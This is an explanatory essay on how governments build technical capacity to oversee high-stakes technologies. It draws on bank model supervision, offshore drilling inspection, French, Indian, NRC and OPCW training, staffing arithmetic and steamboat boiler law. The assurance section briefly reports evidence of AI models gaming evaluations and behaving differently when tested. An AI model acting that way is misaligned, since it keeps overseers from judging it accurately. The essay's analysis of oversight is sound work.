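# Building State Technical Capacity to Oversee High-Stakes Technologies

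## What technical capacity for oversight consists of

Technical capacity for oversight is a state's ability to judge a technology for itself, through its own people, methods, access and authority. Governments have needed it wherever a useful technology could also do great harm, from the steamboats that American inspectors examined in the nineteenth century to the artificial intelligence (AI) models that public bodies test today. The company that builds a reactor, drills a well or trains a model knows more about it than anyone outside the company, and supplies most of what officials hear about its safety. Officials who cannot check this information have to trust it, whatever legal powers they have.

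Some of that trust is unavoidable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, takes up the philosopher John Hardwig's argument that modern knowledge always rests on trust in experts whose reasoning non-experts cannot verify. No regulator checks every weld, but one with technical capacity can check the claims on which most depends, and can decide which claims those are without the company's advice.

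### An example from banking: Basel II

A bank must hold capital, meaning its owners' money, to absorb losses on its loans. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. An early international accord, Basel I, sorted loans into a few broad risk classes. Its successor, Basel II, allowed large banks to estimate risk with their own statistical models once a supervisor had approved them. The model estimated how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would then lose, and a formula converted these estimates into a risk weight. Minimum capital was 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, so a €1 million loan with a risk weight of 50 percent required €40,000 of capital. Halving the risk weight would halve the capital required, so a bank saved money when its own model produced low estimates of risk.

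In February 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed American regulators' preparations to oversee banks' models. Bank examiners planned to review how each bank validated its models, compare some models across banks and test particular assumptions, with support from national teams of quantitative specialists. The agencies had also trained staff in the ways banks might manipulate the new systems. But they were competing with one another and with the banks for the same few specialists. GAO supported going ahead but warned that regulators already faced tighter limits than banks on hiring and keeping talent.

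*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is harsher. It argues that banks disclosed their models but supervisors could not tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and that the consequences came to light only in the 2008 financial crisis. The dates make the link to the crisis rather weak. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 and the United States planned to follow in 2008, so the new credit-risk models had barely begun to determine banks' capital requirements when the crisis broke.

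Better evidence comes from how German loans performed after supervisors approved the models used to assess their risk. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so some loans came under the new approach while others waited under the old one. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used this staggered start to compare them, and found that banks systematically underreported risk, more so where they had more to gain. The Cato Institute's summary of an earlier version, also titled *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, reports that loans under approved models had lower reported probabilities of default, yet borrowers defaulted on them more often. The reported probabilities were lower even when the researchers compared loans to the same firm in the same year. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the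 risk their models left out. Supervisors had delayed each approval until they felt comfortable with the model, but their comfort was evidently a poor guide to its accuracy.

In a review that began in 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks and ordered the banks to correct more than 5,000 deficiencies (ECB, 2021). Risk-weighted assets under the investigated models rose by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. The ECB acknowledged in its project report that some deficiencies came from differing national readings of the rules or a lack of earlier guidance, so not all of them were attempts by banks to understate risk.

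Behn and colleagues' evidence led them to favour simpler rules, which demand less of supervisors, whereas the ECB kept the models and had more skilled staff scrutinise them. Either approach can restore supervisors' ability to apply a rule. A government that can do neither must continue to take the banks' models on trust.

### The six components

Lists of what an overseer needs overlap a good deal. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring national policies, covers an oversight body's independence, legal authority, funding, staff and expertise. Engin and colleagues instead list abilities: to use a system, understand it, inspect it, contest its operator's claims, enforce rules and adapt as the system changes. To have these abilities, an overseer needs six things: people, training, test methods and equipment, access, authority to stop work, and independence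 with steady funding.

The American offshore drilling inspectorate, part of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), shows how the components of technical capacity depend on one another. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, a government board reviewed the inspection programme. Its findings are unusually specific about the inspectorate's weaknesses, but they do not prove that better inspectors would have saved the rig, because the board was not investigating the cause of the explosion.

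Without enough staff, checks become rare or shrink to paperwork. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with 5 for 23 in the Pacific. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had lost 36 percent of its staff since 1983, while offshore oil production had nearly tripled. Staff also need expertise. Sociologists of science distinguish the expertise needed to talk credibly with specialists from the expertise needed to do their work, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* places most AI regulators in the first category. According to a working paper described in Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill*, one MMS employee thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise in containing a deepwater blowout.

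Inspectors without training can miss visible faults, or have to learn the technology from the company they are inspecting. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw US offshore drilling, had no formal course or examination for inspectors. New inspectors learned from experienced ones for as long as each office chose, and the agency preferred recruits who had already worked in the oil industry. Some inspectors told the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board that they relied on company representatives to explain the equipment. ProPublica's *Federal Inspectors Clueless About Cementing, Oil Spill Panel Finds* cites the co-chairman of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, who said that inspectors asked about the cementing that seals a well had told the commission "we have to trust the companies".

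Without test methods and equipment, even a skilled inspector can offer only an opinion. No federal rule governed cementing procedures at the time, so inspectors had no standard to measure the work against. They spent much of their time on a platform reading the operator's own safety-test reports, as many as 34 in a single visit. In AI, the science needed for testing is also incomplete. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain dangerous AI, notes that benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for scoring models, often miss important capabilities, and that officials have no settled way to turn a score into a level of risk.

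Without access, an overseer can judge only what the company chooses to show. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) defines access to AI systems as the ability to interact with them and obtain relevant data without unreasonably intruding on privacy, and treats oversight without it as theoretical. Access to an oil platform was easier to define but still hard to get. Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some facilities, unannounced visits were rare, and several inspectors reported that operators shut down work in certain areas while inspectors were aboard.

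Without authority to stop work, an overseer who finds a danger can only report it. MMS did have this authority. Its inspectors could order a faulty part or a whole facility to shut down at once, and it stayed shut until the agency allowed a restart. But inspectors could use this power only on faults they found and were willing to record.

A regulator's willingness to enforce rules depends on its independence. Without independence, it softens its findings under pressure, and without steady funding, it loses staff, training and equipment in the first lean years. MMS also collected revenue from the wells it policed, which gave it "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to the commission, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Individual inspectors faced pressure too. One inspector cited several violations on his first day on a platform, and the company complained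 about his manners before he got back to the office.

### The terms of oversight

An inspection is an examination against a stated criterion by someone who did not make the thing being examined. A builder who double-checks a weld is doing quality control, and an outsider who examines it without a criterion is not inspecting it either. An evaluation, in this field, is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and it may have no pass mark. A test showing that a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises is an evaluation. It becomes part of an inspection only after somebody has decided what percentage is too high.

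Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, based on evaluations and other evidence. Many evaluations can still provide little assurance, especially if the system can behave differently when tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites evidence of models gaming their evaluations and notes that a test may show what a model can do without showing what it conceals.

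A hold point is a step that work may not pass until the overseer agrees. Supervisors' approval of bank models was one, and the German results show that a hold point achieves little when the overseer cannot judge the work. Staged deployment means releasing a technology to a few users, then more, then everybody, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. It suits technologies whose faults appear only in use, provided that someone reads the evidence before the next step.

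Delegation means letting company employees or private firms make findings on the regulator's behalf. A third-party assessor is an organisation other than the developer or regulator that examines a product or a company. Regulators use both to do more with a small staff, but they still need enough skill of their own to notice a bad finding.

An overseer is captured when its judgement becomes biased towards those it oversees. This can happen without bribery, and even when the overseer is well funded. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the independent commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident found that the relationship between Japan's nuclear regulator and the utility that ran the plant amounted to "regulatory capture". Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, which treats capture, lack of resources and poor expertise as separate problems, found no sign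 that the regulator was short of resources, so a larger budget would have been the wrong remedy.

### Builders and overseers

A cadre is a standing body of specialists whom the state recruits, trains and employs for one kind of work. Engineers who carry out projects form a builder's cadre, and engineers who check them form an overseer's cadre. The same person could do either job, and may have the same degree for both, but success differs between them because an overseer sometimes has to keep closed a bridge that builders are employed to open.

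Many states created a cadre of builders but neglected to create one of overseers. Builders' salaries are easier to justify because people can see a finished road but not an accident that was prevented. Starting with builders is also defensible, since someone who has built a bridge knows where bridges fail. But ministries go wrong when they assume that their builders' skill already amounts to oversight, because builders approving their own work doesn't count as inspecting it.

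Engin and colleagues make a related distinction for digital technology, between governing *with* digital systems and governing *over* them. In their example of fraud-detection software, a government that uses a private supplier has to oversee the supplier, while one that builds and runs its own software has to answer for its own decisions. Hiring programmers lets a government build the software but doesn't settle who checks it. For the most advanced AI, overseers are also harder to find, because private companies do most of the building and a government cannot count on having builders of its own to recruit as overseers.

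### Frontier models, and why governments want to test them first

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract. The leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further for particular kinds of work.

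This way of making AI models affects oversight because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after it is built, whereas a bridge's designer specifies the load it will carry. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that developers could forecast fairly well how a model's prediction error would fall as they added data and computing power, but that models sometimes showed abilities nobody had forecast.

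Lawmakers have used computing power as a rough marker of which models deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold ten times higher. This marker is becoming less reliable because companies have learned to improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which a count of training operations can miss.

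Governments worry most about AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, about cyberattacks and mass persuasion, and about loss of human control over AI systems. Testing before release gives officials a chance to act while few people can use the model. A company can withdraw a model it offers as an online service, but not one whose files it has published for anyone to download. *The Closing Window* argues that governments need to know even earlier, before developers build systems capable of causing catastrophe or automating AI research. It calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and for protection for employees who speak up. Without such measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

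Officials would learn from such reports that a model exists and what its developer believes about it. To judge whether the developer is right, they need people who can run the tests themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can assess, which disclosure alone does not close.

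## Recruiting and training engineers before the work begins

A government usually discovers that it needs specialists in a new technology when they are scarcest. Universities have barely begun to teach the subject, and the few people who know it well are busy building the technology. The government can compete for those people, as American bank regulators did before Basel II, or train its own. France trained road engineers in the eighteenth century and India trained nuclear scientists in the twentieth, but both countries were training people to build. Overseers need much of the same technical knowledge, along with practice in examining other people's work. American nuclear inspectors and international chemical weapons inspectors have had to acquire both.

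### A school for French road engineers

France created a state corps of road and bridge engineers, the Corps des ponts et chaussées, in 1716. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers, the corps supervised the building of all major roads and bridges and oversaw a national highway plan. In 1744 Daniel-Charles Trudaine, the finance official responsible for roads, set up an office of draughtsmen to survey and plan the country's roads. The office produced the maps known as the Atlas de Trudaine. The corps had too few engineers for the work, according to the École des ponts et chaussées' *Students and engineers*, so in 1747 Trudaine asked Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, an engineer from Alençon, to train recruits inside the drawing office. The course grew into the École des ponts et chaussées, the oldest civil engineering school in the world.

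So the training began 31 years after the corps did, and only once a particular job had exposed the shortage. Perronet had to train engineers while the work was already under way, and his methods suited that. The state employed the students from the start. They learned to draw in an office that needed drawings, and he sent them to road-building sites to learn from the engineers working there. According to the École des ponts et chaussées' *Teaching and research*, fieldwork took up a third of their schooling.

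Until 1796, the school had no professors to teach theory. The more advanced students taught the others geometry, algebra and calculus from books that Perronet recommended, and everyone had to read the set work before the session. The exception was architecture, which leading architects taught. Three times a year the students competed in examinations, which also covered mechanics and hydraulics. Relying on students to teach let Perronet run the school without taking many experienced engineers off the roads, but it worked only while he had strong students. During the Revolution the best ones left for the army, and the school could no longer train those who remained.

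Perronet died in 1794. His successor, Jacques-Élie Lamblardie, proposed a preparatory school that would teach the basic sciences to engineers of every kind. It opened that year and soon took the name École Polytechnique. Its founders meant it to replace the specialist engineering schools, but the École des ponts et chaussées survived as an "application school", where students who had already studied mathematics and physics learned to apply them to structures. Gaspard de Prony, who became director in 1798, ended the system of students teaching one another. A decree of 1804 gave the school three professors and 60 students, under a council that included senior engineers of the corps.

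The new arrangement spared each technical service from teaching calculus itself, but it also restricted who could enter. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, the corps drew its students from Polytechnique, and others could attend only as "free students", most of them foreigners. The school created a regular category for outsiders in 1851. Junior engineers in the roads service could not take the outsiders' entrance examination until 1890, and then only after six years' service.

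The school also tested materials for the state. It opened a small chemistry laboratory for students in 1831, which began testing for the public works department in 1850. A larger workshop followed, where staff tested the strength of about 14,200 samples between 1851 and 1867. These tests let French officials check a supplier's stone or lime for themselves, but the school had existed for a century before it began offering them.

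Most of this history comes from the school itself, which has little reason to discuss alternatives. In the same period, as ASCE points out, Britain left engineers to learn through apprenticeship, and it still built roads and bridges. So a state school was not the only way to produce builders. Its advantage was that the state chose what they learned and employed them afterwards. The founders of engineering education at the American military academy at West Point modeled their program on the French approach.

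### India's nuclear training school

India started much earlier in the technology's development. In a 1944 letter, written before the first atomic bomb was tested, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that nuclear power would arrive in a couple of decades. He wrote that India would then not have to look abroad for experts but "will find them ready at hand". The engineer H.N. Sethna, who later chaired the country's Atomic Energy Commission, treats this sentence as the essence of the programme (Sethna, in *India's Atomic Energy Programme*). Pranab Mukherjee, then India's president, told graduates of the training school much the same in 2013 (Mukherjee (2013), in *Speech by the President of India, Shri Pranab Mukherjee*). Both men were speaking with hindsight. The school opened thirteen years after the letter, and the first institution to follow the letter was a centre for fundamental research,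 which opened in Bombay in 1945.

In 1954 the Indian government set up a Department of Atomic Energy and a research centre at Trombay, near Bombay, with about 130 scientists and technicians. Their first major project was a small research reactor, Apsara, which started up in 1956. Britain supplied the fuel, and the Trombay staff designed and built the rest. Nobody in India had welded thick aluminium plate to the quality a reactor needs, so the engineers worked out a procedure and taught it to the welders. The team that made the control instruments had gained its skills on cosmic-ray experiments. India built its first reactor before it opened a training school in August 1957, so by then it had experienced people who could teach there.

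Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri explained the system in *Training School for Atomic Energy Personnel* (1965), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Each year, committees selected young science and engineering graduates from all over India for a year of specialised training in nuclear science. Those who completed it successfully received posts at Trombay or in the department's other laboratories. Almost every scientist and engineer who joined Trombay came through the school. Shastri said that training new graduates instead of hiring established scientists supplied the programme "without depleting the universities".

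The first year was less orderly than his account suggests. U.C. Mishra, a physics trainee in the first class who later ran the school, describes it in the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre's *BARC Training School, Mumbai* (2018). Trainees received a monthly stipend of 250 or 300 rupees, depending on their degree. The physicists studied at the Bombay research institute, whose building was still unfinished, and the chemists in a textile company's compound. The engineers went to Bangalore because Bombay had nowhere to train them. Senior scientists taught without a syllabus, and some taught badly. The trainees had no tests for four months. Then, in January 1958, the administrators announced weekly tests, and the marks decided each trainee's grade and salary. Physicists who scored above 60 percent entered at the highest of three grades, and those who scored between 50 and 60 percent at the middle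 one. Anyone below 50 percent could take a junior post or leave. The trainees were offered the jobs they had been promised, but they learned only halfway through the course how the level of those jobs would be set. Mishra recalls that the school ran fairly smoothly from the second class onwards.

According to Shastri's table, the school admitted 1,224 people over eight years, with 171 in 1957–58 and between 130 and 173 in each later year. Mishra remembers a smaller first class, of about 141. In one of these years 135 trainees completed the course and took up appointments, and in another 160 did. Since no intake exceeded 173, at least 78 percent of one class and 92 percent of the other finished. At the lower rate, the eight intakes would have produced about 950 trained staff.

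India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, began operating in 1969, twelve years after the school opened. Bhabha's experts were ready by then, but India still bought the station from the American company General Electric as a turnkey project, in which the supplier delivers a complete plant. According to Sethna, the government wanted to show quickly that nuclear power could pay, and chose a proven design. Indian staff chose the site, wrote the tender and evaluated the bids. They also helped, as far as they could, to review the detailed design and to inspect and test equipment. A buyer without engineers would have had to leave most of this work to the seller.

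The school's effect on reactor construction came later. Imports made up 45 percent of the first reactor at India's second station, in Rajasthan, and 30 percent of the second. The share fell to 12 percent at the Madras station and about 9 percent at Narora. Sethna had run the programme, so he was not a neutral source, and Indian manufacturers were also learning during those years, so the school was not the only cause of the decline. But by the late 1970s, when Trombay employed about 3,000 scientists, most of its scientists and engineers had trained at the school.

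The department that trained India's nuclear engineers also designed and ran the reactors, and its own health physicists and radiation protection groups set the safety standards. India had trained hundreds of people who could assess a reactor long before 1983, when it set up a separate nuclear regulator that could employ them to do so.

### How an American nuclear inspector qualifies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees American civilian reactors and trains its inspectors for that role from their first day. Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), a recruit has 24 months to complete the requirements. Managers can give credit for earlier experience but must put their reasons in writing.

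The first stage takes several months, according to the NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023), and consists mostly of private study and tasks done at work. Short courses introduce reactor design and probabilistic risk assessment, a method of estimating how likely a chain of failures is to end in an accident. Others cover inspections, enforcement and handling allegations. Recruits also learn the formal procedures for disagreeing with their own agency, which they may need if colleagues want a finding softened. Recruits who meet all the requirements receive a basic certificate from their supervisor and may then carry out a few inspection procedures, or parts of them, under detailed supervision.

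In the second stage, the recruit continues supervised work while taking general and technical courses. The general courses cover field techniques, tracing a fault to its root cause, gathering information and communicating. The technical courses depend on the speciality, which might be fire protection, radiation safety, cybersecurity or reactor operations. The NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023) sets out the training for operations inspectors, who study the federal nuclear regulations and the technical specifications that limit how a plant may run. They learn how to decide whether safety equipment counts as operable, and use written scenarios to practise grading the seriousness of findings. They also take a course on the make of reactor at their assigned site. If they move to another site, they have two years to complete the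 training for that one.

Many of the formal courses end in a written examination, usually with a pass mark of 70 percent. Trainees who fail can study the material again and retake that part.

The last step is an oral examination before a board of at least three people, ranging from a fellow inspector to a senior manager. The candidate's supervisor may not chair the board. For about two hours, the board describes situations and asks the candidate how he or she would respond. The NRC tells boards to ask few purely technical questions and avoid long tests of memory, since the courses have already tested knowledge. The board can recommend qualification, more work on particular weaknesses before another examination, or no further attempts. A regional or office head then makes the final decision. Once qualified, an inspector can work independently.

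The NRC has a newer route for qualifying resident inspectors, who are stationed at a plant. Trainees learn the daily tasks under a mentor, who judges how they perform each one against a written standard. A supervisor then watches them on site before they may do routine work alone. Finally, a board of current or former resident inspectors gives them a practical assessment under pressure in a simulated setting.

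Qualification can lapse if an inspector misses refresher training. Technical experts who have never qualified may help with an NRC inspection only under the guidance of a fully qualified inspector. An expert on pumps may not know what counts as a violation, what evidence would prove it or how to raise it with the plant's owner.

The Minerals Management Service offered its offshore drilling inspectors far less than this, with no formal course or examination. The NRC's manuals set out its requirements but cannot show how good the resulting inspectors are. The agency collects some evidence on that. Each board reports the weaknesses it found, without naming the candidate, to the headquarters office that oversees the training, so that weaknesses common to many candidates can lead to changes in the courses.

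### Training chemical weapons inspectors to a deadline

The NRC can send a recruit out with an experienced inspector, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had none when it started. The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and requires countries to declare and destroy any they have. The treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, a date nobody could know in advance, and inspections had to begin within weeks of that date.

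*Training of OPCW Inspectors, some problems and possible remedies*, a note from the Dutch research institute TNO, described three possible difficulties. The 180 days might be too few for the secretariat and the training centres to prepare. Countries that had offered to run courses might not have ratified the treaty. The countries that had ratified it might not supply all 160 candidates needed.

A preparatory commission had been working in The Hague since 1993, and it settled what it could before the starting date was fixed. In 1994 it adopted rules for approving training courses, which the new organisation later took over as the OPCW's *Guidelines for the Certification of Training Courses Offered by Member States* (1997). It also kept a second budget in reserve, to take effect on the day of the 65th ratification, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997). Hungary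 provided that ratification on 31 October 1996, which fixed the starting date at 29 April 1997. A group of 148 trainees began a 20-week course in January 1997. By April the commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and the trainees were using three-quarters of them.

The course had three modules, and member states did much of the teaching. Before a national training centre could take part, the secretariat checked its lesson plans and instructors' qualifications and visited the site. The first module covered the basics that all trainees needed and ended with an examination whose questions the secretariat chose. The second trained people in their specialities, and instructors assessed them continuously. In the third, trainees carried out trial inspections at sites in seven countries, including China, Germany and Japan. The guidelines called for the secretariat to base hiring decisions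 on assessments from all three modules.

Even with this preparation, the course ended about a month after the treaty took effect. The OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) reports that 32 trainees left after the second module to prepare for inspections in the United States in late June, so they never did the trial inspections. By 23 May, with the third module still under way, the director-general had decided to appoint 114 people. TNO had also been right to worry about ratification, because the OPCW could employ only citizens of countries that had joined the treaty. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) states that 24 of the 135 trainees who completed the course came from countries that had not yet joined. The OPCW recruited 14 of them later in the year, after their countries had ratified.

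By the end of December the new inspectors had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries, found some errors and inconsistencies in governments' declarations, and watched the destruction of 735 tonnes of chemical agents and components in the United States. The inspectorate did not exist in April but was doing real checks within months. This is good evidence that advance planning can make up for a short deadline, though the number of inspections is weaker evidence of their quality.

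The OPCW could train inspectors in 20 weeks partly because it hired experienced people. For its second course, in 1998, applicants for posts inspecting the chemical industry needed a relevant degree and at least six years of hands-on work in chemical plants, or ten for the senior grade. Years spent in sales, management or government administration did not count. Munitions specialists needed six years with explosives and weapons. Trainees received 75 percent of the basic salary for their grade, plus a daily allowance. Up to 1,500 people applied and 79 passed the preliminary selection, according to OPCW (1998). The course had to teach them how to inspect and what a chemical weapons site looks like, but it did not have to teach them the chemistry.

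Few of the recruits in either year had worked with chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004) acknowledges that the organisation relied heavily on the handful of member states that had experience of such weapons or had programmes to protect against them. It had little choice, since few people outside governments and their armed forces had practical knowledge of nerve agents. But inspectors therefore learned part of their job from governments whose declarations they would later have to check. The secretariat approved the courses and set some of the examination questions, which gave it a partial safeguard.

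By 2004 it no longer needed as much outside help. It had to find about 40 new inspectors that year, on a tight budget, because of departures and a new limit on how long staff could serve. It put the first 20 through a seven-week course, taught almost entirely by its own staff, and then placed them on teams with experienced colleagues. The shorter course worked only because the earlier recruits were there to finish the training on the job.

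### How many people to hire

Staff leave every inspectorate, so a government that wants to enlarge one has to hire more people than it adds. Suppose that an office starts with N<sub>0</sub> staff, hires h people a year at a steady pace and loses a fraction a of its staff each year. At any moment the number of staff is growing at the rate of h minus a times the current number. After T years it will be

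N(T) = N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−aT</sup> + (h/a)(1 − e<sup>−aT</sup>)

The first term is the number of original staff who remain. The second is the number of people hired since then who have not left.

If an office of 36 has to reach 160 in four years and loses 15 percent of its staff a year, the share of the original staff who remain at the end is e<sup>−aT</sup> = e<sup>−0.6</sup>, or about 0.55. Both staffing figures come from government AI testing bodies. About 20 of the original 36 will remain, so the other 140 must come from new hires. This requires h = 140 × 0.15 / 0.45, or about 47 hires a year. Over four years, the office hires about 186 people to grow by 124.

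That calculation assumes recruits are useful from the day they arrive. If each needs a year to qualify and only qualified staff count, anyone hired in the fourth year won't qualify in time, and some earlier recruits will leave before they finish training. The office would then need to hire about 67 people a year. After four years it would be paying about 223 people, 63 of them still in training. If nobody left during training, 58 hires a year would be enough, which is one reason to promise trainees a post, as India did.

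The 15 percent is an assumption, and the answer depends a good deal on it. It depends even more on the length of training.

| Yearly attrition | Hires a year if recruits count at once | If they need one year to qualify | If they need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 49 | 76 |
| 15% | 47 | 67 | 110 |
| 25% | 58 | 89 | 154 |

The last column corresponds to the longest training time the NRC allows its inspectors. An office that took that long to train people and lost a quarter of its staff each year would have to hire more than four times its original staff every year. An office can move towards the left of the table by hiring people who already know the technology, as the OPCW did, or by letting recruits do limited, supervised work before they qualify.

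Starting earlier also reduces the number of engineers an office has to hire each year. With 15 percent annual attrition and a year of training for each hire, an office that needs 160 qualified staff must hire about 67 people a year if it has four years, or about 55 if it has five. Once it reaches 160, it still has to replace about 24 of them every year.

The formula leaves out the work of training recruits. About 100 OPCW staff helped to train the 20 recruits of early 2004, most of them on top of their normal duties. An office of 36 that took on 67 recruits in its first year would have nearly two trainees for every experienced staff member. It would have to borrow teachers from elsewhere, as the OPCW did in 1997, or let the best students teach the rest, as Perronet did.

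## What makes an inspection a real check: American steamboats, 1838 to 1860

A skilled inspector can achieve little if the law gives him no test to apply and the equipment's owner pays his fee. The United States inspected steamboat boilers this way under its first federal safety regulation, passed in 1838, and replaced the system in 1852. The boats and the danger were much the same under both laws, so comparing the results gives some idea of how much difference better inspection makes.

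The danger was worst on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the typical machinery. A boat carried up to seven iron boilers, each some 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with a fire at one end and two flues, pipes that carried the hot gases through the water. The water kept the flues cool enough to hold their strength. But the pumps that refilled the boilers ran off the main engine, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fires burning at landings to save time. The water then boiled down, the exposed iron weakened, and the boiler could burst. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Estimates of the deaths they caused in the three decades to 1848 range from about 2,200 to 3,270.

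### The Franklin Institute experiments

In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis, killing at least 40 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury Secretary gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science that was already planning its own inquiry. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the experiments from 1831 until the final report in 1836. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a history of the period's boiler inspectors, the team built two small test boilers, one with a glass window for watching the water. They also took full-sized boilers to a quarry and blew some of them up.

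Bache's team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen. Many people had believed that it did and that the hydrogen then exploded, and witnesses had reported a blue flame. The team also found that injecting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and that injecting more water lowered it further. This contradicted a theory that the injected water flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

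Red-hot metal was still dangerous. Walter Johnson, the team's chemist, plunged hot iron into water, measured the steam, and found that nine pounds of red-hot iron produced about one pound of it. He calculated that water returning over the bare flues of a typical boiler could raise the pressure to 906 pounds per square inch (psi), several times what the boats normally carried.

These results also mattered for inspection. If ordinary steam burst weak or overheated iron, an inspector could look for the weakness in advance and check that the boat had a reliable way to keep its boilers full. Examining the iron beforehand would have done little good if a mysterious gas caused the explosions.

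Few boatmen heard about this for more than a decade. The report appeared in instalments in the Institute's journal and in a separate printing of only 500 copies. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, began another study of explosions, and his report included long extracts from the Institute's. The government printed 10,000 copies of it in 1849. Langlois and colleagues may be too generous in calling that year a possible watershed in popular understanding, since steamboat engineers in Cincinnati had complained that scientific books were too obscure for most of them to follow. Other engineers did not want to read them. When the steamboat Knoxville blew up at New Orleans in December 1850, the captain of a nearby boat reported that its engineer had refused a pamphlet on explosions that day, saying he "had no use for such books".

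### An inspector without a test

In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Less than three months later Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the law that steamboat reformers had sought for years. It required hull inspections every year and boiler inspections every six months. An owner without the inspectors' certificates lost his licence and faced a $500 penalty for running the boat.

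The act required the federal judge of each district to appoint inspectors who were "skilled and competent" for the work and had no interest in making engines or boilers. But it required a boiler inspector only to make "a thorough examination" and certify his opinion on whether the boilers were sound and fit for use. It set no pressure limit and prescribed no test, so nobody had a legal standard by which to show that an inspector had passed a bad boiler.

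Owners paid the inspector $5 for each inspection. Where a judge had appointed several inspectors, the act did not stop an owner from choosing the most lenient, or from trying another after a refusal. Benjamin Silliman, a chemist at Yale, warned in 1838 that steamboat companies would buy inspectors who earned so little. Bernhardt reports that the more conscientious inspectors climbed inside the boilers, but that most did a cursory job and some collected their fees without visiting the wharf. Owners later said they missed the old inspectors, who "never gave them any trouble".

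A suitable test already existed. French inspectors pumped water into a boiler at more than its working pressure to see whether it held. Because water hardly compresses, a boiler that fails this hydrostatic test splits or leaks instead of exploding. A committee of the Philadelphia city councils had recommended the test in 1824, fourteen years before the act. Langlois and colleagues judge that even a careful visual inspection was close to useless without it.

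Congress relied more on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could go to prison for ten years, and in a lawsuit the explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise. Neither threat had much effect. Injured passengers brought few suits, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Engineers hated the presumption of guilt, which helped push them to campaign for a new law.

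### What Congress changed in 1852

The U.S. Congress's amending act of August 1852 ran to 44 sections and dealt with nearly every weakness of the first.

| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | The district judge | The judge, the customs collector and a federal supervising inspector, with the Treasury's approval |
| How inspectors earned their money | $5 from the owner for each inspection | A government salary of $200 to $2,000 a year, depending on the port |
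| Boiler test | None specified | Water pressure at one and a half times the working pressure, every year |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 psi for a standard new boiler |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire "skilful" ones | Inspectors examined and licensed them each year |
| After a refusal | No rule | No board could inspect again until the owner had dealt with the objections |

The 110 psi limit applied to a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good iron plates a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with this standard. A thin cylinder's safe pressure is proportional to its wall thickness divided by its diameter, so a 48-inch boiler made of the same plate would rate about 110 × 42/48, or 96 psi. An old or worn one would rate lower. The Treasury had to supply instruments of uniform construction so that a boiler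 would get the same result in Pittsburgh as in New Orleans.

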